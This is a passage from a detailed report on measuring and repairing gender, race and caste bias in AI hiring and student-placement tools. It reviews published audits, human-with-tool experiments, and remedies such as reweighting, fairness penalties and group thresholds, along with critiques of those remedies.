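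Gao and colleagues tested 14 models, including four released in 2026. They gave each model a job posting and a candidate's profile and asked for a yes-or-no decision on whether to offer a phone interview. The table shows eight of the models. Positive numbers are gaps, in percentage points, that favour Black candidates or women, and "n.s." marks gaps that are not statistically significant.

| Model | Released | Black candidates | Women |
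|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | −2.12 | −1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | +0.35 (n.s.) | +5.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | +3.01 | +0.84 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2025 | +1.04 | +2.12 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 2026 | +1.04 | +0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | +0.14 (n.s.) | −0.11 (n.s.) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | +0.67 | +0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | +1.60 | +0.67 |

Nearly all these gaps are much too small to breach the four-fifths rule. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which recommended about 28% of the women and 22% of the men, an impact ratio of 0.79. The four 2026 models, all released by April, had gaps of at most 1.6 points. Newer models may behave differently.

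### Why the results disagree

Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between the 2023 and 2024 models. But GPT-3.5 is their only model from 2023, and other tests of it have given different results. An and colleagues found that it favoured women. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé tests of the same version of ChatGPT 3.5. One found extensive gender and racial bias, and the other found none. The model's age can't explain that difference, so much of the disagreement must come from the tests.

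One important difference between tests is how much information the model gets about the candidates. *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) used 332,044 job advertisements and asked models whether an equally qualified man or woman should get an interview. Only gender distinguished the candidates, so the models had little else to base a choice on. Most of them favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs, and their choices matched traditional stereotypes.

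Chat models that see a full résumé have mostly favoured women slightly. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found a slight preference for women and for non-White candidates. *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models and found that seven were biased against men in at least one industry, most strongly in healthcare. The results for race are less consistent, partly because studies that don't separate Black men from Black women can miss opposite effects on the two groups.

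More realistic prompts don't always produce larger gaps. An and colleagues included job descriptions and locations but still found gaps of only 1–2 points. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page had caused the gaps they found, but removing it made little difference. The warnings against discrimination in their prompts may have contributed, although the short prompt had the same warnings and showed almost no gap.

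Gaebler and colleagues suspect that the preference for women and non-White candidates comes from the extra training that developers use to correct bias. This could also explain why the ranking models in the 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan behaved so differently from chat models, but it remains a hypothesis. An employer can't predict from these studies what its own model will do, so it has to test that model with its own prompt and jobs, and test again whenever the model, prompt or jobs change.

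### Caste and religion in Indian applications

American lists of names can't be used to test for caste bias, and many Indian names, including most of those in Shukla's study, don't clearly indicate caste. An auditor should therefore use surnames that do, along with other signs of caste that appear in Indian applications, such as a scholarship for Scheduled Caste students. The auditor should also test for bias related to the applicant's college. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) found that, in an American setting, newer models had less gender and racial bias but still had significant bias related to educational background.

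*RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) tested for bias by caste, religion and other traits in advice about pay and prices, not in hiring. The study used 39,150 prompts in English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Each prompt gives one fact about a person, such as caste, religion or disability, and asks for a number. In one of the four tasks, a computer science graduate gives their college and grade average and asks what salary to expect from campus placement. Across all four tasks, nine models' answers differed by 20.2% on average between prompts that differed only in the fact about the person.

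The 20.2% figure doesn't reflect the direction of the differences. Suppose a model predicts 500,000 rupees for a Dalit student (from a Scheduled Caste) and 600,000 for a Brahmin student. The gap is 100,000 divided by the average of the two amounts, or 18%. If the next prompt produces the reverse, the average gap is still 18%, although neither group is worse off overall.

Nair and colleagues therefore also measured how consistently each model ranked the groups, on a scale from 0 (no consistent order) to 1 (the same order every time). For caste in English, Claude Opus 4.7 had an average gap of 12.5% and a consistency of 0.27. Sarvam 105B, a model developed in India, had a gap of 38.3% but a consistency of 0.09, which is not statistically significant. Its answers look more erratic than consistently biased against particular castes.

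The results for religion varied between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave higher figures to Jains and lower ones to Muslims, Christians and Sikhs, while Claude Opus 4.7 gave much more similar figures across religions. The clearest pattern was for disability, where several models gave lower figures to people with an intellectual disability than to people without one.

A low salary estimate could lead a graduate to ask for less. Even where each job has a fixed salary, as at the college Shukla studied, it could discourage students from applying for better-paid jobs.

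There is less evidence about hiring itself. Nair and colleagues cite two studies, including Zaveri and Shah's *Caste and Occupational Identity in Large Language Models* (2025), as evidence of caste-linked bias in résumé screening and in the occupations that models assign to people. They add that attempts to remove the bias have introduced new harms.

### Résumés written with AI

Applicants also use language models to write their résumés, and a screening model might rate those résumés higher. An auditor can test this by having a language model rewrite students' own résumés without adding any facts, then giving both versions to the screening model. Trying several writing models makes sense because the screening model might give higher ratings to text from a similar model.

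Such a preference would hurt groups that use these tools less. Suppose rewriting raises the chance of an interview from 50% to 60%, and 80% of men but only 40% of women do it. Then 58% of the men and 54% of the women get interviews, even if the screening model ignores gender. A test that only swaps names would not find this gap, because both copies have the same text.

### Auditing a single decision

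Tests with invented résumés don't identify the real applicants whom a model has harmed. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a method for finding them in an applicant tracking system, the software employers use to manage and often rank applications. The auditor scores each application twice, once as it is and once with the protected attributes and their known proxies set to the values of the most favoured group. The difference is

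$$\Delta = s(x) - s(x'),$$

where $s$ is the score, $x$ the real application and $x'$ the altered one. If the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, the method flags the decision for human review. In one of Barach's examples, a rejected woman's score rises from 28.1 to 66.3, enough to pass.

Barach tested the method on simple logistic regression models, not on a real applicant tracking system or a language model. The models were trained on two public datasets: Adult, which contains American census records and whether each person earned more than $50,000, and COMPAS, which contains data on reoffending. On Adult, reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest differences would find 55% of the people who were denied a positive decision because of their protected attributes, while choosing decisions for review by group membership would find 6%. This is weaker evidence than it seems,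 because the same double scoring ranks the decisions and defines who counts as harmed.

Some of the Adult results also don't fit the description of the method. Treating everyone as a member of the favoured group should mostly raise scores, but it lowered men's scores by 7.5 points on average. It changed only 0.9% of decisions from rejection to acceptance, and about 7% from acceptance to rejection. This may be because the experiment compared people with an average person instead of a favoured one. Anyone using the published code should check this first.

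Reversing every flagged decision raised women's impact ratio on the Adult dataset from 0.08 to 0.45, still far below the 0.8 threshold. Barach attributes the remaining gap to inputs such as education and working hours, which the method treats as legitimate even though they are related to gender. An auditor testing a language model would also have to decide which words in a résumé to change and score both versions several times, because a single changed answer may be noise.

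## Testing the recruiter and the tool together

A hiring process can treat women and men differently even if its screening tool treats them alike in every test, because people usually decide what to do with the tool's scores. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. If recruiters always follow the tool's advice, its selection rates are also the employer's. If they ignore it, an audit of the tool is irrelevant to who gets hired. If they override it for only some applicants, they can create a gap between groups or close one, and you can't tell which from the tool's own figures.

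### What to record at each stage

Let $r$ be the share of a group that the tool recommends, $a$ the share of recommended applicants who get an interview, and $b$ the share of the others who get one anyway. The group's interview rate is

$$i = r\,a + (1-r)\,b.$$

An audit of the tool measures only $r$. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for the same kind of job over a year, and recruiters open only recommended applications:

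| Stage | Women | Men | Impact ratio for this step | Impact ratio since application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,000 | 1,000 | | |
| Recommended | 400 | 400 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Opened | 300 | 360 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Interviewed | 170 | 240 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Hired | 40 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

The tool shortlists women and men at the same rate ($r = 0.4$), and each later step passes the four-fifths rule on its own, but the overall interview and hire rates both fail it. Recruiters interview 42.5% of the recommended women and 60% of the recommended men ($a$), and nobody the tool didn't recommend ($b = 0$). If they had also interviewed 5% of the women it didn't recommend, the women's interview rate would have been 20%, and its ratio to the men's rate 0.83.

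*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes a similar result from a 2019 experiment by Peng and colleagues, who gave people lists of candidates that already balanced women and men. This reduced the bias in people's choices in some professions, but in others they still strongly preferred one gender. The caste gap in Shukla's placement records appeared only at the interview, which also shows why each stage matters.

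For each applicant, an employer should therefore record the tool's score, whether the recruiter saw it, and the applicant's place in the list. It should also record whether the recruiter opened the application, contacted the applicant, held an interview and made an offer. Applicants' replies should be recorded too, because otherwise someone who turned down an interview looks the same as someone who was never offered one. When recruiters go against the tool's advice, recording a short reason helps the auditor see whether they apply the same standards to everyone. A placement office that uses forecasts needs the same kind of record, including which staff saw a forecast and which companies received the student's name.

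### Recruiters and recommendations at Jobindex

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, has unusually good records of this kind. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, an algorithm has recommended 100 candidates for each job before they search. Recruiters can go through this list and then search for more people, or skip it and search from the start. The search results hide names, photographs, ages and gender.

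Kaya, who works at Jobindex, and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters checked the recommendations for 37,070 jobs and skipped them for the other 21,695. To assess the algorithm alone, the researchers calculated what would have happened if Jobindex had automatically contacted the top candidates on each list, matching the number the recruiter actually contacted. Where people hadn't stated their gender, they inferred it from first names, a method about 99% accurate for the names it could classify.

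Their measure is women's selection rate divided by men's, so a value below 1 means women were selected less often. The algorithm alone scored 0.70. These are the averages for the recruiters:

| Candidates | Recruiters who skipped the list | Recruiters who checked it | Of these: from the list | Of these: from later searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in the results | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
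| Opened | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Contacted | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

Recruiters made the algorithm's list more balanced, and the jobs where they used it had the most balanced results. Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination is "more than the sum of its parts". They suggest that closer attention to each candidate leads to fairer choices, since the ratio is higher among the people recruiters contacted than among those they only saw.

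The evidence that recruiters corrected the algorithm is fairly strong. In the jobs where they checked its list, its top candidates scored 0.71 and the people they contacted scored 0.85, and both figures cover the same vacancies. The reason is less clear. Recruiters couldn't see gender in the search results, so they may have guessed it from the CVs, or women's CVs may have looked better when read in full.

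The evidence that seeing the list made recruiters fairer is much weaker. Recruiters chose when to use it, often according to the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. The measure also counts everyone with a CV online, whatever their occupation, so a batch of vacancies for electricians lowers the ratio even if recruiters treat women and men alike. The algorithm offers a rough check, because Jobindex never retrained it during the study. Its top candidates scored 0.70 across all jobs and 0.71 in the jobs where recruiters checked the list, which implies about 0.68 in the others. Recruiters therefore improved on the algorithm by about 0.14 when they looked at its list and 0.13 when they didn't. Most of the apparent benefit of combining the two probably comes from the mix of jobs. (The paper's text also gives the difference between the two groups of recruiters as 0.063, but its own averages,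 0.854 and 0.813, differ by 0.041.)

The averages also hide large differences between occupations. For these figures, the researchers compared women and men with CVs in the same job category:

| Job category | Majority among the CVs | Women's contact rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|
| Hairdressing and personal care | 63% women | 3.19 |
| Medical secretary | 88% women | 2.43 |
| Childcare | 64% women | 0.73 |
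| Executive management and boards | 75% men | 1.39 |
| Electrician | 81% men | 0.59 |
| Telecommunications | 76% men | 0.37 |

Women had the higher contact rate in only 13 of 87 categories. The ratio was below 0.8 in nine of the ten most male-dominated categories. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may try to compensate when one gender dominates a field, but that would explain only cases like childcare and executive management, where the minority gender did better. They didn't compare the categories with and without recommendations, so it's unclear whether the tool widened any of these gaps.

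Differences between individual recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation in the ratio, so retraining a few people would probably change little. Jobs with more balanced contact lists had no fewer positive replies from candidates. But the records don't cover the most important decision, because Jobindex doesn't know whom its clients hired.

### People following biased advice

Kyra Wilson's team invented the advice themselves, which gave them much more control over it. They recruited 575 people in the United States through an online research platform and got usable data from 528. They analysed 1,526 screenings for 16 occupations, eight well paid and eight low paid. In each screening, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two of the five were White men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good résumés, and the fifth was plainly unqualified.

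Participants first chose without advice. In later rounds they saw recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or completely biased. The researchers set the moderate bias to match the résumé rankings of three real language models, and reversed it for some participants. The table shows how often participants chose both White men and only one of the other two qualified candidates.

| How often the advice favoured White men | Well-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
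|---|---|---|
| No advice | 49% | 41% |
| Never | 9% | 14% |
| About a quarter of the time | 25% | 23% |
| Half the time | 49% | 54% |
| About three quarters of the time | 75% | 70% |
| Always | 90% | 85% |

People followed moderately biased advice almost exactly and resisted completely biased advice only a little. Because everyone had to choose three candidates, the 90% figure corresponds to selection rates of about 95% for the White men and 55% for the others, an impact ratio of 0.58. Moderate bias in favour of White men gives a ratio of about 0.71 for the well-paid jobs. Both ratios fall below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule.

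Distrusting the AI's advice only partly protected participants from its influence. Those who called the advice unimportant mostly resisted it when it was extreme and matched common stereotypes, such as White men for well-paid jobs. When equally extreme advice went against the stereotype, they followed it like everyone else. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that this is why policies calling for a human in the loop are not enough.

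The experiment probably exaggerates how closely recruiters would follow biased advice. The four qualified candidates were equally good, so participants could easily use the advice to break a tie without choosing a worse candidate. They were not professional recruiters, had nothing to gain or lose from the result and could not look for other candidates. Jobindex recruiters could look for others, and they departed from the list. The experiment also covers race among men only, so it can't show how people respond to advice biased against women. It does show that human review can fail even when the reviewers choose about evenly between the groups without advice.

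### AI interviews and AI assessment

Some employers use AI to collect information and leave the judgment to people. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested this with a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. The firm randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Recruiters then reviewed every interview along with a standardized test and decided whether to make an offer.

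In the AI group, 9.73% of applicants received offers, compared with 8.70% in the human group. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. Recruiters knew who had conducted each interview and gave the AI interviews higher scores, which could mean they were harsher after interviewing someone themselves. But if they had simply lowered their standards for the AI group, the people hired from it should have performed worse. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 revision reports no decline in these hires' productivity.

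In a survey after the interview, 3.30% of applicants in the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% in the human group. This is encouraging but not firm evidence of fairer hiring. Only 14% of those invited completed the survey, the researchers compared many answers, and applicants can feel fairly treated without having an equal chance of an offer. When applicants could choose, 78% took the AI interview. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian cautions that voice agents are probably best suited to high-volume, structured jobs. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study.

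AI assessment can also affect who applies. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) report two field experiments on technology recruitment. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Might AI boost gender diversity?* (2023), AI assessment narrowed the gap between women and men in completing applications, apparently because women expected less bias from it. Evaluators who saw the AI's scores also stopped rating women lower than men.

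*How AI recruitment reduces gender bias in traditionally male-dominated workplaces*, an account by the vendor Sapia.ai, adds that among the 500 evaluators, those who saw applicants' gender chose more men, while those who saw neither gender nor score chose equal numbers of women and men. Hiding gender therefore worked as well as adding an AI score and is much cheaper.

A newer experiment found that technology can discourage women from continuing with a job application. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) invited about 3,300 applicants for American technology jobs to the next stage of recruitment. Of those who only had to confirm their interest, 85% did so, compared with 40% of those asked to record answers to set interview questions. Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview. The recording seems to have been the problem,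 because it made little difference whether applicants expected a person or AI to assess them.

The AI tool and professional recruiters then separately scored the 1,019 completed interviews. The AI read only transcripts, while the recruiters heard or watched the applicants.

| | Men | Black, Hispanic and other underrepresented applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who completed an interview | 59% | 32% |
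| Recruiters' top quarter | 63% | 30% |
| AI's top quarter | 48% | 37% |
| AI's top tenth | 42% | 42% |

The AI's shortlist was more diverse than the recruiters', as the researchers say, but the AI selected men and women at less equal rates. Recruiters selected women at about 85% of the men's rate, which passes the four-fifths rule, while the AI selected men at about 64% of the women's rate, which fails it. The AI's gap could still be fair if the women who completed the interview were better candidates, which is plausible because more women had dropped out.

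The best evidence for the AI's judgment is that its scores predicted who would have a new job or role a year later better than the recruiters' scores did. But both were weak predictors, with the AI's scores explaining 2% of the variation and the recruiters' scores 0.6%. Most of the largest American companies used the same interview platform, so some applicants may have got their new jobs through the same algorithm, which would make the AI look more accurate than it is.

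### Comparing the tool with the people it replaces

Supporters of hiring tools often argue that a biased tool is acceptable if recruiters are worse, and recruiters can be worse. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) cites a field study by Pisanelli in which automated résumé screening cut the gender gap in interview invitations by almost two thirds compared with recruiters. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci calculated that their tool would have to be substantially biased against women before it produced less gender diversity than hiring without AI.

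The argument is a good reason to compare the tool with recruiters, but the result depends on the employer. At Jobindex the algorithm alone was less balanced than the recruiters, and in Wilson's experiment people chose evenly until they saw biased advice. An employer can't assume its own recruiters are as biased as those in another study.

Doing better than the recruiters is also a low standard. If a tool raises women's impact ratio from 0.60 to 0.75, women are better off, but the ratio still fails the four-fifths rule. The employer should then ask whether a better tool, or a simple change such as hiding gender, would do more.

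Most employers keep their recruiters, so they need to compare recruiters working with the tool to recruiters working without it. Jobindex could have done this by hiding the recommendations for a random half of its vacancies. The two halves would have had a similar mix of jobs, so a lasting difference in whom recruiters contacted would have been due to the recommendations. An employer can run the same trial when it introduces a tool, as long as it follows applicants through to the hiring decision and keeps some vacancies without the tool long enough to compare the two groups.

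## Reducing a disparity and checking the repair

When an audit finds a gap worth closing, a college or employer can change the training data, the way the model is trained, or the threshold that turns a score into a yes or no. Which of these it can change depends on who built the model.

| Point of repair | What changes | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The weight, number or content of the training records | Whoever trains the model |
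| Training | The quantity that training tries to minimize | Whoever trains the model |
| Threshold | The score needed for a "yes", sometimes separately for each group | Anyone who receives the scores |

Masking gendered words in résumés, for example, is a repair to the data.

### Reweighting the training data

Reweighting makes some records count for more than others during training. For each combination of gender and outcome, the weight compares the actual number of students with the number there would be if gender and placement were unrelated:

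$$w = \frac{\text{expected count}}{\text{actual count}}, \qquad \text{expected count} = \frac{n_{\text{gender}} \times n_{\text{outcome}}}{n}$$

Of the 215 business students in the file, 76 are women and 148 have jobs. If placement were independent of sex, the expected number of women with jobs would be $76 \times 148 / 215 = 52.3$. The actual number is 48, so each woman with a job gets a weight of $52.3 / 48 = 1.09$.

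| | Actual count | Expected count | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placed women | 48 | 52.3 | 1.09 |
| Unplaced women | 28 | 23.7 | 0.85 |
| Placed men | 100 | 95.7 | 0.96 |
| Unplaced men | 39 | 43.3 | 1.11 |

The weighted placement rate is $52.3/76$ for women and $95.7/139$ for men, and both come to 68.8%.

The weights do not change the model's inputs, so its predictions can still differ between women and men. Recalculating the lookup table with these weights changes its probabilities from 20%, 72% and 94% to 19%, 71% and 95%. With a threshold of 0.5, every student is classified the same way as before, so the selection rates are still 78.9% for women and 75.5% for men. Women's average predicted probability was 4.6 percentage points higher than men's because of their better school marks, and it is now 4.8 points higher.

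The weights don't remove the gap between women and men with similar marks either. Among students with marks of 70% or more, weighting raises the women's placement rate from 86% to 89%, but the men's stays at 100%. Calculating separate weights for each band would not help here because every man in the top band found a job, so there is no unplaced man whose weight could go up.

Reweighting may offset past discrimination by employers when a model is used to draw up an interview list. But in a model that selects students for coaching, it can make women's prospects look better than they are, so that fewer women get help.

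Reweighting has also narrowed gaps without closing them in other datasets. *FAIREDU* (Pham, Do and colleagues, 2024) compares several repairs, partly using results from an earlier study. On the Adult census data, reweighting raised women's impact ratio from about 0.15 to 0.55. For Portuguese pupils, the ratio's distance from 1 fell only from 0.17 to 0.14.

Pham and colleagues propose a different repair to the data. Their method uses regression to predict each input $x$ from the protected attributes $a_1, \dots, a_k$, and keeps only the part that the attributes don't predict:

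$$x_{\text{new}} = x - (\beta_0 + \beta_1 a_1 + \dots + \beta_k a_k)$$

This raised the ratio on Adult to about 0.84, but it can also take away a real advantage. Among the business students, 48.7% of the women and 36.0% of the men had a high school mark. If a high mark counts as 1, subtracting each group's average leaves 0.51 for a woman with a high mark and 0.64 for a man with one. She loses credit because other women also did well. (The method adjusts an input only if its link with the protected attributes is statistically significant. The p-value here is 0.07, so it would leave this input alone, but the same gap in a larger class would trigger the adjustment.)

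### Copied records and leaked answers

Some developers try to repair data with a form of oversampling that copies records from the smaller group until the groups are the same size. This evens out the number of women and men but doesn't close the gap in their placement rates. Duplicating the records of all 76 women in the file would give 152 records, 96 of them for women with jobs, and the women's placement rate would still be 63.2%.

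Jindia and Chawla (2024), in *Fair and Transparent Student Placement Predictions*, used oversampling on 670 student records from Kaggle. They first added records of students without jobs until both outcomes were equally common, which brought the total to 878. A tool that explains individual predictions then showed the model leaning towards "placed" for female students, so they added women's records until there were 634 for each gender, or 1,268 in total. In their example from the new model, gender no longer pushed the prediction towards "placed".

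The study reports accuracy, precision, recall and F1 (which combines precision and recall), but doesn't report selection rates or errors separately for women and men. It therefore can't show that the forecasts became fairer.

The gain in accuracy is also doubtful. The researchers kept 20% of the data for testing but don't say whether they did so before or after oversampling. Their totals include all 670 original records, which suggests that they oversampled first. The 634 women's records come from 195 women, so each woman appears more than three times on average. If a record appears three times and a random fifth of the data goes into the test set, a copy in the test set has a 96% chance of having another copy in the training set. The model can then reproduce a memorized outcome instead of predicting it. A developer can avoid this by splitting the data first and oversampling only the training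 set.

The paper also gives the final model's F1 as 88%, 93.34% and 95.88% in different places, and it explains one student's forecast partly with the statement that "the patient has had a heart disease".

A different kind of leak probably affected *Designing for Ethical AI*, which ran seven automated machine-learning tools on the file of 215 students. These tools choose and tune a model with little help from the user. The thesis rated all seven fair to women and men, and five made perfect or nearly perfect predictions. Marks and work experience can't predict placement that well, since students with very similar records had different results. The thesis suggests overfitting as the cause, but the salary column is a more likely one because it is blank for students without a placement.

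Four of the tools made no errors, so they automatically satisfied equal opportunity and equalized odds. Their gaps between the genders' selection rates still ranged from 5.3 to 15.9 points. An error-free model selects exactly the students who found jobs, so these gaps only show how much the actual placement gap varied between small test samples.

The thesis was also lenient in its ratings. It set a limit of 10 points for a fair difference in equalized odds, but rated one tool fair even though its difference was 24.7 points. A college that relied on these ratings would see no need for a repair.

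### A fairness penalty in training

Training normally looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. A developer can add a penalty for differences between groups:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{fairness}}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much fairness counts relative to accuracy. A strict constraint, which rules out models whose gap is too large, works like a very large $\lambda$.

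The lookup table shows what a penalty can do. Let $L_{\text{prediction}}$ be the average squared error and $L_{\text{fairness}}$ the squared difference between women's and men's average predictions. Training then chooses these probabilities for the three bands of school marks:

| $\lambda$ | Below 60% | 60% to just under 70% | 70% or more | Women's lead in average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
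| 0 | 20% | 72% | 94% | 4.6 points |
| 1 | 21% | 73% | 93% | 4.3 points |
| 10 | 24% | 79% | 86% | 2.7 points |
| Very large | 30% | 89% | 73% | 0 |

With a very large penalty, students with the best marks get a lower forecast than students with middling marks. High marks are more common among the women, so lowering the forecast for high marks is the easiest way to close the gap. This also harms the 50 men with high marks, all of whom found jobs. A model with more inputs can usually satisfy the penalty in less absurd ways, but the developer should still check which forecasts changed.

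This penalty promotes demographic parity. A penalty based only on the women and men who found jobs would be closer to equal opportunity. Because the effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on the scale of both terms, developers have to try several values and compare them on data they did not use for training.

### Separate thresholds for each group

A threshold repair changes who gets a "yes" without changing the model. With a cut-off of 70% in the school exam, the lookup table selects 37 women (48.7%) and 50 men (36.0%). To select men at the same rate, the college would need to add 18 men, and it could draw them at random from the 55 in the middle band. The men's true positive rate would rise from 50% to about 63%, close to the women's 67%.

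A man with 65% would have about a one-in-three chance of selection, while a woman with the same percentage would have none. This is disparate treatment, so its legality is doubtful in many places.

Assafuah, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Stage Framework for Bias Detection and Mitigation in AI-Driven Recruitment Systems*, combined all three kinds of repair. They used 45,175 records from Adult and treated an income above $50,000 in the 1994 American census as a stand-in for being hired. These are women's impact ratios after each stage:

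| Stage | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Reweighting and oversampling | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Fairness penalty or weighting in training | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Separate thresholds | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Every ratio was lower after the second repair than after the first, although the researchers credit the combination. Most of the improvement came from the thresholds. A standard tool that only sets group thresholds reached ratios of 0.95–0.98 with an accuracy of 79–80%, while another that only reweights the data reached 0.45–0.73. The best argument for the researchers' own method is that it had smaller gaps in true positive rates than the threshold-only tool, at 4–8 percentage points instead of 8–19.

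The largest drop in accuracy was 4.2 points, for the neural network, which fell from 81.6% to 77.4%. Only a quarter of the people in the data had the higher income, so rejecting everyone would be right 75.2% of the time. The neural network therefore lost about two thirds of its advantage over rejecting everyone.

The random forest lost only 0.6 points of accuracy, and the researchers recommend it for that reason. But its true positive rate fell from 64% to 44%, so an employer using it would miss more than half of the suitable candidates. The published gaps and ratios imply that its selection rate rose from about 7% to 14% for women and fell from about 35% to 17% for men. Much of the improvement in the ratio therefore came from selecting fewer men.

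A ratio of 0.804 is also barely above the four-fifths rule's minimum of 0.8. When the method searches for thresholds, it heavily penalizes only ratios below 0.8. The published ratio is an average over five random splits of the data, so some splits may have failed the rule.

The study first measured gaps by race, age and gender. Before the repair, the models selected 44–45% of people aged 45 to 60 and 2–5% of those under 30. The results after the repair cover only gender, so the thresholds could have widened the other gaps. Assafuah and colleagues acknowledge that income is a noisy substitute for hiring and that they used a single dataset. Their results show that thresholds can close a large gap, but not what a real employer would lose by using them.

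### Repairs to a system the college can't change

A college that buys its forecasts from a vendor usually can't change the training data or the model, so it can only adjust the scores it receives. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, tested six such adjustments on 168,550 records of first-semester students at a public college in Ontario. They couldn't experiment on the vendor's model, so they built a similar one and treated it as a black box. The model predicted who would finish their programme on time, and advisers would contact the students predicted not to.

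Two of the repairs helped the wrong group because they favoured whichever group was smaller. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for 91.6% of them, compared with 75.6% of domestic students. One repair widened this gap from 16 to 21 percentage points. The other changed 706 predictions, all for international students. The share of struggling international students who wrongly got a favourable forecast, and so would get no call from an adviser, rose from 56% to 77%.

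The researchers then changed the rule to favour the group with the lower rate of predicted success. The first repair now narrowed the gap to 8.6 points, but it also missed 50% of struggling domestic students instead of 44%. The second repair changed nothing, because its other steps also relied on the disadvantaged group being a minority.

A third repair aimed for equal true positive rates between women and men:

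| | Women before | Men before | Women after | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful students with a correct forecast | 96.6% | 93.1% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Struggling students with a forecast of success | 56.1% | 40.6% | 83.7% | 73.4% |

The gap in the first row almost disappeared, and the gap in the second row shrank from 15.5 to 10.3 points. The college would now miss most struggling students of both genders, but an auditor who looked only at gaps would still approve the repair. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for repairs that improve the figures on a dashboard while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse.

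A fourth repair pushed every group's rate of predicted success towards 50%. That would flag about half the students, or roughly 100 per adviser at a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students. The remaining two repairs changed few or no predictions. No repair clearly helped the students whose gender was unknown, but a benefit would have been hard to detect because the test included only 42 of them.

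The error rates come from a replica at one college and probably won't hold elsewhere. The mistake about group size can happen elsewhere, because any repair that assumes the smaller group is worse off will fail when it isn't. Among the 215 business students, women are the smaller group, and the lookup table already selects them at a higher rate than men. Before using a repair, a college should check which group the software will favour, and set the favoured group according to the harm it wants to reduce.

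### Searching for an equally accurate model

A developer may be able to reduce a gap without treating anyone differently by gender. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that many models can be equally accurate and still select different people. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 50 of each are suitable:

| | Model A: men | Model A: women | Model B: men | Model B: women |
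|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable people selected | 40 | 30 | 35 | 35 |
| Unsuitable people selected | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% | 40% | 40% |

Both models select 80 people, 70 of them suitable, and both classify 160 of the 200 applicants correctly. Choosing model B therefore raises the impact ratio from 0.6 to 1 at no loss to the employer.

In the United States, such a model can determine the outcome of a lawsuit. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes the usual test for disparate impact. The plaintiff shows that a neutral practice affects a protected group differently, and the employer can respond that the practice serves a legitimate business need. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need without undue hardship. Finding one usually requires access to the trained model or much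 of its training data, so the developer can search far more easily than a rejected applicant can.

To run the search, the developer trains many models with different inputs, settings or random starting points, discards those that are clearly less accurate, and compares the impact ratios of the rest. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends comparing different types of model first, because this takes little effort. This can help, as Pham and colleagues found decision trees less biased than logistic regression across their seven datasets. But it would have helped Assafuah and colleagues very little, because their three types of model all started with ratios of about 0.2.

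*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) treats the search for a fairer model as a stopping problem. The firm continues as long as the likely reduction in disparate impact is large enough to justify training another model. This responds to critics who object that a duty to search could go on forever because the next model might always be fairer. Returns fall quickly if every model comes from the same random process. After $n$ models, the chance that the next one is the fairest so far is $1/(n+1)$, which is about 5% after 20 models and 1% after 100. Changing the process, for example by adding a new input, can make further search worthwhile.

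It is harder to show that no better model exists. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) defines a less discriminatory alternative as one that is at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and strictly better in one of these respects. It uses a statistical test by Liu and Molinari (2026) that assumes no such alternative exists and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. With a small sample, the test may miss an alternative that does exist.

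### Checks on a repair

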